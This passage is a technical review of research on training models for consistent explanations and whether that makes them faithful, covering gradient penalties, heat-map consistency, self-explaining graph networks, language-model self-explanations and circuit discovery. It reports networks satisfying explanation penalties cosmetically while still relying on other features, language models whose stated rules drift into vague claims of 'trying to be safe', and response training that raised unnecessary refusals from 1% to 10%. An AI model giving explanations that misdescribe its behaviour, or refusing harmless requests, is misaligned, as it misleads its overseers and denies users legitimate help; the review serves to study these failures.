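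$$0.99\,x_1+\tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-0.98\,x_1)-\tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-1.02\,x_1)$$

behaves almost exactly like Model B. It has a gradient of (½, ½) at $(1,1)$, but its output drops by 1 without $x_1$ and by 0.01 without $x_2$.

Testing inputs outside the data exposes the difference. If we shuffle the columns separately and happen to draw the baseline (0, ½), integrated gradients gives Model B scores of 0.98 and 0.01. A penalty on Shapley values would also detect it, since they depend on the outputs at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. But the developer then has to care about the model's behaviour on inputs that never occur. A Shapley penalty can also miss differences between features, because their Shapley values can be equal even when small changes in one of them have no effect, as with $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$.

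### Real and cosmetic compliance in trained networks

The algebra shows that both outcomes are possible but not which one training will produce. Model B needs a slope that changes abruptly, so anything that favours smooth functions should make Model B less likely.

In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) observed this in a small network with two input features. To make the network ignore the second feature, they penalized the gradient with respect to that feature at the training points. The gradient there became nearly zero, but between those points the class boundary still curved with the second feature. Adding a strong penalty on the size of the weights, which makes the function smoother, straightened the boundary. Training the network to give the right answer over a range of values of the second feature also straightened it, without any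 extra smoothing.

They also prove a version of this for Gaussian processes, a family of statistical models whose smoothness one can set directly. Even if the output's slope with respect to the irrelevant feature is zero at every training point, changing that feature can still change the output. The lower bound on this change shrinks only as the functions become smoother.

Gradient penalties can still change how a model behaves. In another experiment, each image paired a handwritten digit with a simple coloured decoy that revealed the label during training but misled the network in the test. After ordinary training, the network's test accuracy was 15%, little better than guessing among ten digits. A gradient penalty on the decoy raised accuracy to 73%, so the network must have depended less on the decoy. Combining the penalty with training on altered decoys raised accuracy to 97%.

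In text classifiers, the outcome depended on how much of the network the attribution covered. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained a model to classify film reviews while penalizing explanations that differed from the words people had marked as reasons. They required plausibility rather than symmetry, but the loss works in the same way. They checked whether attribution methods outside the loss also came to match the marked words more closely. The table gives the match on a scale from 0 to 100.

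| Attribution method | Ordinary training | Penalty on last-layer attention | Strict limit on attention rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Gradient times input | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| DecompX | 57.5 | 57.8 | 81.3 |

Attention weights measure how strongly a layer draws on each word. Attention rollout combines them across all layers, and DecompX traces each word's contribution through the whole network. Penalizing the last layer's attention more than doubled the match for that layer's attention but barely changed the match for the other methods in the table. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the network can satisfy this penalty in its top layer while lower layers continue to use other words, which resembles Model B.

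A mild penalty on attribution rollout had little effect. Requiring the rollout penalty to stay close to its lowest achievable value changed the results of all the attribution methods, as we would expect if the network had come to rely more on the marked words. But the network's F1 score on the standard test, which balances missed cases against false alarms, fell from 94.4 to 91.1. This evidence is indirect because it comes from comparing attributions with one another instead of altering the words. It still suggests that an improvement is probably cosmetic if it appears only in the attribution method used for training.

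In these experiments the mismatch was a side effect of training, but researchers have also altered explanations deliberately.

### Flattening the map

A model can also reduce a penalty by making all its scores small. If the penalty is again the squared difference between two gradients, replacing $f=x_1$ with $0.1x_1$ cuts it from 1 to 0.01, although the model still does not depend on $x_2$. A classifier that only compares its output with a threshold could scale the threshold by the same factor and make the same decisions.

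Heo and colleagues found signs of this in the decoy experiment. The gradient penalty shrank gradients across the whole map, including on the digit, which the network was supposed to use. The typical size of the gradient on the decoy was 0.0023 with the penalty, compared with 6.7 for a network trained on altered decoys. But the decoy's gradient was 26% as large as the digit's with the penalty, and 5% as large in the network trained on altered decoys.

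Completeness limits this escape for integrated gradients. Shrinking all the scores means shrinking the difference in output between the input and the baseline, which usually makes the predictions less confident and raises the task loss. But completeness fixes only the total, so the model could still satisfy a smoothness penalty perfectly by spreading that total evenly over thousands of pixels. The map would not show where the evidence is.

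Dividing the scores by their overall size before applying the penalty removes the reward for shrinking them. PEAR already avoids this problem because correlations don't depend on scale. Neither approach excludes Model B, whose scores are equal without being small.

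## What experiments show about consistency training and faithfulness

A model can reduce a penalty on its explanations by relying on different features, like Model A, or by changing little except its gradients, like Model B. To tell which happened in a trained network, researchers need a measure of faithfulness that the network was not trained to improve. Few experiments include a clear measure of this kind, and the results depend heavily on what the loss compares the explanation with.

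### Matching heat maps of brain scans

If we mirror a photograph, its heat map should flip with it. Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC), a training method from 2022, rewards a network for this. For each image $x_i$ in a batch of $n$, it picks a random crop and flip $T_i$ and adds the loss

$$L_i=-\log\frac{\exp\big(s(T_i\,g(x_i),\;g(T_i x_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\big(s(T_i\,g(x_i),\;g(T_j x_j))/\tau\big)},$$

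where $g$ is the Grad-CAM heat map, $s$ is the cosine similarity of two maps, and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss falls when the transformed heat map matches the heat map of the transformed image. It also falls when the heat maps of different images become less alike, which rules out the cheapest form of consistency. If every image got the same uniform map, all the similarities would be 1, and in a batch of 16 the loss would be stuck at $\log 16\approx2.8$.

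The comparison with other images probably makes the loss favour concentrated maps, whether or not the network relies on a concentrated area. Grad-CAM scores are never negative, so two maps have zero similarity only if they don't overlap, and small bright spots overlap less than large ones do.

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, tested CGC on a ResNet-50 that classified three kinds of tumour, using 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients. Radiologists had outlined each tumour, but the training didn't use the outlines. The table gives averages over five splits of the patients.

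| Measure | Ordinary training | With CGC |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Brightest pixel inside the tumour (pointing game) | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of the heat map inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region removal (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The last measure divides the scan into 70 regions and removes them in order of their average score. The heat maps clearly moved towards the tumours, but the three faithfulness measures give conflicting results on whether they became more faithful. Insertion and deletion both rose by 0.05, less than their standard deviation across the five splits. We would expect equal rises if the retrained network simply gave higher probabilities to partly hidden scans, with a ranking no better than before. Scoring a random ranking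 on each network would have tested this.

A heat map that moves towards the tumour could even become less faithful, because both networks may rely on the surrounding anatomy. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a classifier can predict the tumour type in this dataset from information outside the tumour, such as which slice of the brain someone chose to include. For pituitary tumours, both networks were right more than 94% of the time, yet the heat map's brightest pixel fell inside the tumour in only 7% of scans without CGC and 13% with it.

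The experiment used one dataset, one architecture and one random seed. Some of the random crops kept as little as 8% of the scan and may have cut out the tumour, in which case a faithful explanation would have to change. Akter and colleagues also show mirrored scans whose heat maps look more alike after CGC, but they did not measure consistency. It is therefore unclear how much the loss improved consistency, or whether greater consistency helps.

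### Taking the target from interventions

Jiao and colleagues argue that making two heat maps agree is useful only if the heat maps are already faithful. They use as their target a list of regions found by hiding parts of the image and watching how the output changes, rather than a gradient-based map.

The search divides an image into regions, starts from a black canvas and repeatedly reveals the region that most increases the score

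$$\Psi(S)=p(S)+c(S)+\big[1-p(X\setminus S)\big].$$

Here $p(S)$ is the probability of the predicted class when only the regions in $S$ are visible, $p(X\setminus S)$ is its probability when those regions are hidden, and $c(S)$ is higher when the network's prediction is more decisive. The search stops once $p(S)$ reaches 0.7 and returns an ordered list of regions $r_1^*,\dots,r_k^*$ that are nearly enough for the prediction on their own.

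The next step is to mirror the image and require the network to prefer the mirrored regions in the same order. Write $q_i(r)$ for the score of revealing region $r$ at step $i$ in the mirrored image, after the regions from earlier steps. The submodular ranking loss averages

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(q_i(r)-q_i(r_i^*)+\delta\big)$$

over all steps and all competing regions $r$, where $r_i^*$ now stands for the mirrored region. ("Submodular" refers to a kind of function with diminishing returns, for which this sort of greedy search works well.) Each term is zero once the right region beats the competitor by the margin $\delta$. The search can't be differentiated because it consists of discrete choices, but the scores it compares can be. A second term, $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.7-p(S_k)+\delta)$, penalizes the network if the whole list of mirrored regions doesn't bring the probability up to the stopping point.

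Model B's trick would not work against the ranking loss, which depends on outputs when whole regions are missing. Model B's gradient was misleading because it described only the effects of tiny changes.

Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on 100 categories of photographs. For comparison, they fine-tuned it with CGC, replacing Grad-CAM with a gradient-based map designed for transformers.

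| Measure | No penalty | CGC | Ranking loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 92.6% | 93.3% |
| Stability when mirrored | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

The ranking loss improved the insertion score by 52.1% and lowered the deletion score by 62.2%, while CGC made both worse. The ranking loss also improved both scores on a larger transformer, raising insertion from 0.43 to 0.55 and lowering deletion from 0.14 to 0.02.

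However, the evaluation is very close to the training target. Jiao and colleagues run the same search and, as it reveals regions, record $p(S)$ to measure insertion and $p(X\setminus S)$ to measure deletion. Both quantities are part of the score that the loss uses, so the improvements are on something the network was trained on. The comparison also puts CGC at a disadvantage, because the competing method was trained with the search used to evaluate both.

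Even so, practice with black regions doesn't fully explain the improvements. A network that had only learned to tolerate missing regions would have kept its probabilities high during deletion too, but here they dropped. The network itself changed, so that its outputs depend more on the regions that the search picks out. The experiments leave open whether any other explanation of the network became more faithful. Jiao and colleagues checked a gradient-based method only for whether it pointed at the object, and its hit rate barely changed, from 86.6% before training to 86.4% after. The search's hit rate rose from 82.4% to 89.1%.

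Much of the doubling in stability, from 0.14 to 0.27, could come from smaller explanations alone. Stability is the overlap between the regions found in the original and mirrored images, divided by the total area they cover. If that total exceeds two-thirds of the image, the score is multiplied by the fraction left uncovered. The ranking loss shrank the average explanation from 55% of the image to 31%, which mostly avoids this penalty. Two random selections that each cover 55% of an image would score about 0.08, and two that each cover 31% would score about 0.18.

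Accuracy on altered photographs can be measured without an explanation method, so it avoids these problems. Averaged over crops, rotations, distortions and changes of scale, it rose by 0.55 percentage points for a ResNet-50 and 0.33 for a newer convolutional network. On ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual poses and settings, the transformer scored 36.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 40.9% with the ranking loss. But CGC achieved more than half of that gain, reaching 39.1%, despite its worse insertion and deletion scores. Greater robustness is evidence that a network has changed, but not that its explanations have become more faithful.

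### Which part of the loss does the work

An older experiment on text classifiers makes it possible to separate the effect of an explanation penalty from the effect of making the model smoother. In Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, the method, called REGEX, has two parts:

- The robustness part penalizes large input gradients and searches for small changes to the words' embeddings that alter the output most, then trains the network to resist them.
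- The explanation part makes the network's attention weights match its integrated gradients scores, both on the full text and on a copy that masks the lowest-scoring words.

Li and colleagues measured faithfulness by altering the text. Sufficiency is high if the top-scoring words alone preserve the prediction, and comprehensiveness is high if deleting them lowers the prediction's probability. The loss didn't directly optimize either measure. The table shows both measures for film-review sentences, using DeepLift and scaled attention, which multiplies each attention weight by its gradient.

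| Training | DeepLift: sufficiency | DeepLift: comprehensiveness | Scaled attention: sufficiency | Scaled attention: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Explanation part only | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Robustness part only | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Both | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

Li and colleagues conclude that robustness is important. Their comparison with ordinary training supports the stronger conclusion that the explanation part helped only when combined with the robustness part, and then only modestly. On its own, the explanation part barely affected sufficiency and lowered comprehensiveness. This fits the earlier finding by Heo and colleagues that a gradient penalty changed a small network's decisions much more when they also made the network smoother.

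Li and colleagues also scored random selections of words, a control that the brain-scan experiment lacked. On Amazon reviews of pantry goods, the sufficiency of integrated gradients nearly doubled, from 0.27 to 0.52. But the sufficiency of random words rose from 0.25 to 0.55, so the network had become better at classifying fragments of any kind, and the explanation ended up slightly worse than chance. DeepLift's improvement on the same reviews exceeded that of random words. Its sufficiency rose from 0.19 to 0.82, and its comprehensiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.52 while that of random words fell.

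Agreement between separately trained classifiers also rose. Li and colleagues trained four copies from different starting weights and, like Zafar and colleagues, compared the top-scoring quarter of words from each. The average overlap across the six pairs rose from 36% to 49%. The overlap with an untrained classifier stayed at about 20%, so the explanations had not simply become more alike regardless of the model. Consistency and faithfulness rose together here, but the robustness part is the more likely cause of the gain in faithfulness.

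### Explanations that reproduce themselves

Some networks produce an explanation as a step towards the prediction. A self-interpretable graph network, for example, might take a molecule as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. It gives each edge a score from 0 to 1, weights the edges by these scores and predicts from the weighted graph. If we feed the weighted graph back into the network, it often produces different scores.

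Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, trained networks to reproduce their own explanations. If $G_s^{(1)}$ is the first explanation and $G_s^{(2)}$ is the one the network gives when it receives $G_s^{(1)}$ as input, the additional loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SC}}=\big|G_s^{(1)}-G_s^{(2)}\big|.$$

The network is first trained normally. The part that encodes the graph is then frozen, and the parts that score edges and predict labels are fine-tuned with a consistency loss. The argument for this loss is that a faithful explanation $G_s$ preserves the prediction for the full graph, $f(G_s)=f(G)$, and that if $G_s$ captures what drives the prediction, running the model on $G_s$ should produce the same explanation again.

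Tai and colleagues state that faithfulness implies self-consistency. Consistency training relies on the converse, that self-consistency implies faithfulness, which is false. For example, a network that gives every edge a score of 1 always returns the whole graph as its explanation. This explanation is perfectly self-consistent, and it fully preserves the prediction because no edges are missing.

One network learned almost exactly this. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for several designs. The table shows two of them, GAT and SMGNN, on a dataset about which molecules cause mutations. Only SMGNN has a penalty on the size of its explanations. Infidelity is the share of molecules whose predicted class changes when the network sees only the explanation, and agreement measures how well the scores separate edges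 marked as relevant from the rest.

| Network | Average edge score | Infidelity | Agreement with marked edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 88.66% | 0.37% | 91.71% |
| GAT, self-consistency training | 99.99% | 0.00% | 81.79% |
| SMGNN | 20.50% | 1.72% | 98.12% |
| SMGNN, self-consistency training | 9.55% | 0.61% | 98.30% |

GAT's explanations became perfect by the infidelity measure, but they no longer single out any part of the graph. The SMGNN result is much better evidence of a gain, because its explanations shrank by half and still preserved the prediction more often. If the network had lowered infidelity by raising its scores, the explanations would have grown. SMGNN showed the same pattern in detecting benzene rings, where the average score fell from 47% to 35% and infidelity fell from 2.07% to 0.97%.

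Tai and colleagues caution that self-consistency training has a natural advantage on the infidelity test, because both feed the explanation back into the network. They prefer to measure agreement with marked edges. This shows whether an explanation picks out the chemically relevant part of a molecule, but the network could be using other parts. Removing the explanation and testing the network on the rest of the molecule would provide new information, but they consider this test unreliable because the networks never trained on such inputs.

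They also show that some of the benefit doesn't require training. Their alternative runs the network twice and reduces each edge's score in proportion to how much it changed between passes. This improved agreement with the marked edges in all 16 combinations of network and dataset, because the unstable scores were mostly on irrelevant edges. Infidelity sometimes improved and sometimes got worse.

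A size penalty that is too strong can also cause problems. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, found that self-explaining graph networks can give explanations unrelated to how they infer the label. Tai and colleagues attribute such failures to overly strong pressure for small explanations. The penalty therefore has to be strong enough to stop the network from returning the whole input as its explanation, but not so strong that the explanation no longer reflects the evidence the network uses.

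### Changing the explanation or the behaviour

The two ways of becoming consistent are easy to separate when a language model explains itself in words. Suppose a model's stated rule is to refuse requests to stereotype people, but it complies with one. We can change either the rule or the response.

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, train models in both directions. They ask a model for an explanation $e$ of how it handles a class of requests (the question $q$) and separately for a response $y$ to one such request $x$. A scoring function $\phi(e,y)$ measures whether the explanation fits the response. Training raises the average score by following the gradient

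$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\nabla\log p(y\mid x)+\nabla\log p(e\mid q)\big)\,\phi(e,y)\Big].$$

The first term makes responses more likely if they fit the explanation, and the second makes explanations more likely if they fit the responses. Either term can be used alone. The model writes the explanation without access to its response, so it can't simply describe that response.

In an experiment where explanations could be checked, Pres and colleagues taught a model to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. For 50 coins, the model also learned to state the probability. For the others, it saw only sequences of flips, and it could imitate these coins but couldn't describe them. On 40 of them, its stated probabilities had an $R^2$ of −0.23 against its own flips, which is worse than stating the average every time. Training only the explanations on these 40 coins raised $R^2$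 to 0.65. On the remaining 10 coins, which were held out from this training, $R^2$ reached 0.64, close to the 0.62 of a model taught the true probabilities of the 40 coins directly.

Here, training targets faithfulness directly, because the loss scores each stated probability by how well it predicts the model's flips. The results on held-out coins show that the model didn't just memorize 40 new numbers.

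The second experiment used refusals, where no formula can decide whether a response fits a rule. A jury of language-model judges, each with a different ethical outlook, supplied the score. The jury found the model more consistent after training the explanations, the responses or both. To test faithfulness separately, Pres and colleagues asked a different language model to predict whether the trained model would refuse new requests, with and without its explanation. They report the gain

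$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}},$$

which is 1 if the explanation removes all errors, 0 if it doesn't help, and negative if it misleads.

Before training, the gain was −0.09. Training only the explanations raised it to 0.81, and training both explanations and responses raised it to 0.66. Training only the responses lowered it to −0.29, even though the jury's consistency score rose. The model had learned to follow its own rules as the jury read them, but those rules were still too vague for an outsider to predict its behavior. After response training, attacks meant to elicit harmful answers succeeded 0.5% of the time, down from 15%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%.

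This is the clearest case in these experiments of consistency rising without faithfulness. Pres and colleagues could see it only because they used a judge that had taken no part in training. In another test, that judge used the explanations to write new requests that the model should refuse. The model refused 36% of them before training and 92% after explanation training. Response training raised the rate to 62%, but a control that rewarded good responses without showing the jury any rule raised it slightly more. The improvement from response training therefore didn't depend on consistency with a stated rule.

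Pres and colleagues also had to block trivial solutions. For example, a model is consistent if its explanation is that it refuses everything and it then does so. Without safeguards, explanations often drifted towards a general claim of trying to be safe, which fits almost any response. The remedies included asking for explanations in a fixed format, penalizing unnecessary refusals and choosing judges who would interpret a vague rule differently. The training data also mattered because a second model complied with nearly every request in the training set, which left too few refusals to tell a vague rule from a precise one, and both scored equally well.

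### Explanations that keep up with the model

Explanations can become outdated during the training meant to improve them. A common method is to record how a model behaves, write correct explanations of that behaviour and train the model to produce them. But training also changes the behaviour, so the model may learn to describe how it used to behave.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested this with explanations about a single cue. In one task, a multiple-choice question comes with a hint such as "A", and the model has to say how its answer would change without the hint. The experimenters find the correct explanation by deleting the hint and running the model again. The training loss is

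$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_M(e\mid q)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{M_0}(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_M(y\mid x)\big)\big].$$

The first term trains the model $M$ to give explanations that were correct for the original model $M_0$. The second term keeps $M$'s ordinary answers close to those of $M_0$, where KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

The answers changed somewhat despite the second term, so in some cases the old explanation is no longer true of the new model. A model that had only memorized its training targets would still give the old explanation. In these cases, however, the model's explanations matched its current behaviour 79% of the time on the hint questions, 82% on moral judgements and 63% on refusals. When Guo and colleagues removed the second term, the explanations fitted the original model better than the current one.

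Of these experiments, this one most clearly separates what was trained from what was tested. Training rewarded agreement with old explanations, while the test measured agreement with the current model's behavior without the cue. If agreement with the current model's behavior rises at the expense of agreement with the old explanations, the rise can't come from optimizing the training objective more thoroughly.

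Guo and colleagues also used activation patching to look for the cause inside the network. They took two questions on which the same hint had different effects, copied activations from one run into the other, and measured how far each copy moved the answer and the explanation. Across layers and words, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.89. This suggests the model computes its explanation partly from the same internal information as its answer. Some correlation would arise anyway, since both outputs depend on reading the same question. The correlation of 0.53 in the model trained without the second term gives an idea of how much.

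The reason for this is less clear. Guo and colleagues propose that the effect requires training explanations that stay mostly true of the model as it changes. When they rewrote the explanations at every step so that a chosen fraction was correct, the effect appeared at 70% but not at 60%. Yet it also appeared when all the explanations came from a Llama model that agreed with the original Qwen model on only 53% of examples. Perhaps systematic errors do less damage than random ones. The Llama explanations still lowered accuracy about the model's own behaviour from 88% to 69%. A test of different learning rates also produced evidence against the proposal, so it is probably incomplete.

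The model could also explain behaviour that it learned at the same time from other data. Guo and colleagues taught it answers to nonsense questions without training it to explain those answers. It correctly described the effect of a hint on 90.5% of these questions, and on 79.8% of nonsense questions it had never seen. A model without this extra training described the new behaviour no better than chance.

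These results all come from questions that name the cue. A model that correctly reports a hint's effect when asked about it might still fail to mention the hint when asked why it chose an answer. The experiments also trained and tested each model on only one kind of cue.

### What separates the gains from the failures

The experiments with convincing gains compare an explanation with what the model does in a changed situation. Jiao and colleagues hide regions, Guo and colleagues delete a cue, and Pres and colleagues score a rule against responses that the model gave separately. CGC instead compares two heat maps, so the loss cannot detect an error that both share. Self-consistency training for graph networks falls between these approaches. It also compares two explanations, but the network computes the second from an altered graph and bases its predictions on the explanation, so the scores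 affect the output.

Comparing an explanation with the model's behaviour isn't enough if the explanation can't be wrong. "Every edge matters" and "I try to be safe" both pass this comparison because they exclude so little. The successful versions add a requirement that makes an explanation falsifiable, such as a limit on its size or a demand that it state specific conditions.

REGEX doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because its explanation part only makes attention agree with integrated gradients. But that part did little by itself, and the gains came mainly from the robustness part. The robustness part acts on the model's outputs around each input, so it changes the function instead of its scores at one point.

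This pattern comes from a handful of experiments that differ in models, tasks and measures, so it is suggestive at best. Only Jiao and colleagues compared an intervention-based target with a map-matching target on the same network, and they scored both with their own search. Matching heat maps may still help in some cases. The brain-scan results are also compatible with a gain too small to detect with one seed and five splits.

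## Whether circuits meet the same requirements

A circuit describes how a network computes its output, so it could show whether training changed the network or only its attributions. But a circuit is also an explanation, and the methods that find circuits score internal components much as attribution methods score pixels. The requirements for input features have counterparts for these components.

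### Unused, redundant and rearranged parts

The dummy axiom extends easily to circuits. A component does nothing for a task if overwriting its activation never changes the output, whatever the input and whatever the other components do. Such a component should score zero and be left out of the circuit. Activation patching gives it zero automatically, because the score is the change in output when a component's activation is replaced with one from another run.

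A score of zero doesn't prove that a component does nothing, because another component may fill in for it. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2, an early language model. The task was indirect object identification, in which the model should continue "John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Cutting any one of three connections between components left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while cutting any two reduced it to about 31%. Single cuts would give all three connections scores near zero. But each has a Shapley value, which averages its effect on accuracy over every order of removal, of about 23 percentage points. This is because each connection has a one-in-three chance of being removed second, which is when accuracy drops sharply.

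It is harder to credit redundant parts equally with a circuit than with a list of scores. Suppose either of two components is enough for a task. Treating them equally means including both or neither, but a circuit with both is larger than necessary, and a circuit with neither doesn't work. A rule that always picks a smallest working circuit therefore can't treat the two components equally.

Implementation invariance is the one requirement that circuits should violate, since two networks can compute the same function in different ways. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built such a pair from noisy units. One network has feedback loops and the other is a simple chain, but at a fixed delay their outputs depend on their inputs in exactly the same way, so no number of input-output trials at that delay can tell them apart. An experimenter who records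 a single internal unit can expect 20-to-1 odds in favour of the right network after about 17 trials.

### Estimating many patches at once

Activation patching requires a separate run for each component, which is slow for a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass:

1. Run the model on the original prompt $x$ and on a changed prompt $x^*$, saving every component's activation $n$ from both runs.
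2. Choose a number $L$ that measures the behaviour, such as the difference between the scores of the two names.
3. Use one backward pass on the original run to compute the gradient of $L$ with respect to every component's activation.
4. Multiply each component's change in activation by its gradient.

The true effect of a patch and its estimate are

$$c(n)=L\big(x\text{ with }n(x^*)\text{ in place of }n(x)\big)-L(x),\qquad \hat c(n)=\big(n(x^*)-n(x)\big)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial n}\bigg|_{x}.$$

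The estimate is exact if the slope stays constant as the activation changes. If the slope varies a lot, the estimate can be badly wrong, for the same reason that gradients fail on functions that level off.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaced the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. Its method, relevance patching, follows the same four steps but treats some quantities as constants during the backward pass. One is the scale factor in normalization layers, which rescale a vector of activations to a standard size. Another is part of the activation function. In GPT-2, this function multiplies its input $z$ by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on $z$, and relevance patching holds that number fixed at its value in the original run.

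A simplified normalization layer shows when freezing helps. It divides a vector by its length, so $(3,4)$, which has length 5, becomes $(0.6,0.8)$. The table shows how the first output changes under two patches.

| Patch | True change | Attribution patching | Relevance patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(3,4)$ to $(-3,4)$ | −1.2 | −0.77 | −1.2 |
| $(3,4)$ to $(6,8)$ | 0 | 0 | +0.6 |

The first patch changes the vector's direction but not its length, so the scale factor stays constant and relevance patching is exact. The second patch only doubles the length, which the layer cancels, so the gradient is right and relevance patching attributes an effect to a change that has none.

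### What the correlations say about the axiom

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with true patching effects on 100 pairs of prompts for indirect object identification, where the changed prompt swapped the roles of the two names. They tested eight language models at three places: the attention layers, which move information between words; the MLP blocks, which process the information at each word; and the residual stream, which sums the outputs of both. The table gives each estimate's correlation with the true effects, with attribution patching first in each cell.

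| Place | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | Gemma2-2B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP blocks | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.471 / 0.622 |
| Attention | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.395 / 0.569 |
| Residual stream | 0.753 / 0.968 | 0.740 / 0.853 | 0.391 / 0.769 | 0.230 / 0.549 |

The gap for the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Large, 0.006 against 0.956, is the largest in the experiment. Relevance patching did better in almost every comparison, but often by much less, and even its best correlation in Qwen2-7B, one of the two largest models, was only 0.622. All these results come from one task with very similar prompts. Swapping two names probably changes the direction of many activations more than their length, which suits relevance patching.

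The propagation rules used in relevance patching break implementation invariance. If a component can only lengthen or shorten the vector before the normalization layer, it never affects the output. Deleting it therefore gives a functionally equivalent network, yet relevance patching gives it credit. This also violates the dummy axiom.

The true effects of patching satisfy the axiom. Once we fix a component, the rest of the network is a function of that component's activation, and the true effect of a patch depends only on that function. Any violation by relevance patching is therefore an estimation error, not evidence against the axiom. However, the experiment shows that a method with this flaw can have much smaller errors overall than one without it. As with attributions for input words, satisfying the axiom doesn't guarantee that a method predicts interventions well.

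### Many circuits in one network

Even with exact effects, there may be no unique circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. In this network, they found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time when run on their own. They then looked for interpretations, which assign a logic gate such as AND or OR to each unit so that the gates' values match the unit's activations. The circuits had an average of 536 interpretations each.

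Some of this variety is probably harmless, since adding a useless connection to a working circuit gives another working circuit. A dummy requirement would remove such duplicates. But Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation. The median number of interpretations also rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

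Pretrained language models are too large for an exhaustive search. Chen and colleagues instead searched GPT-2 for a circuit that could perform indirect object identification with all other connections set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each under 4% of the total, and both were 100% accurate. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of their union, while two random selections of these sizes would share about 46.

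Chen and colleagues conclude that the task has no privileged mechanism. Their own results leave room for doubt, because the few connections the circuits share are unusually important. Only 11 connections were common to all 20 such circuits, but those 11 alone reached over 90% accuracy, and three of them reached 86.7%. Removing the three from the circuits cut accuracy to about 52%, near chance. Chen and colleagues answer that when they split the task by the order of the names, they found good circuits for each half without the three connections. That supports their view, but a search among roughly 32,500 connections may also assemble circuits that can do the task even though the intact model barely uses them.

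In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models for a task that involves copying a word from earlier in the text, using words of different frequency. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but connections found with rare words also helped with common ones. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most of the frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The differences seem to come mostly from the search for circuits, which selects among interchangeable connections.

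The choice of search method also affects which circuit is found. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared relevance patching with EAP-IG, which averages gradients between two prompts much as integrated gradients does. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit), while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. On average, removing a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit.

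That is a failure of responsiveness, like a heat map that barely changes when the network does. Circuits of individual neurons did better, since removing a task's own circuit did far more damage than removing another task's. But these circuits varied greatly between examples. The neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit.

### Different circuits in different networks

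He and colleagues studied whether networks with the same behaviour have the same circuit. They trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether the number of 1s in a sequence so far is odd or even, and all 30 were 100% accurate. For every set of hidden units, they copied the units' activations from one sequence into the network while it processed another, then checked whether the output switched to the answer for the first sequence. They defined circuit size as the number of units in the smallest set that succeeds more than 90% of the time.

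The size was two in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. These sizes are exact because the researchers tested every set of units in all 512 contexts, so neither sampling nor an imperfect search can explain the differences. The sizes depend on the 90% threshold, since a set that succeeds 89% of the time doesn't count. The networks are equally accurate, but they may not be functionally equivalent.

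Language models varied in the same way. He and colleagues examined ten training runs of Pythia-160m that differed only in the random seed. All ended with 91% to 99% accuracy on indirect object identification. In two runs, a single attention head, one of the units that make up an attention layer, was enough for the task. Four runs needed two heads, and three needed three. In the last run, the smallest working set the search found had five.

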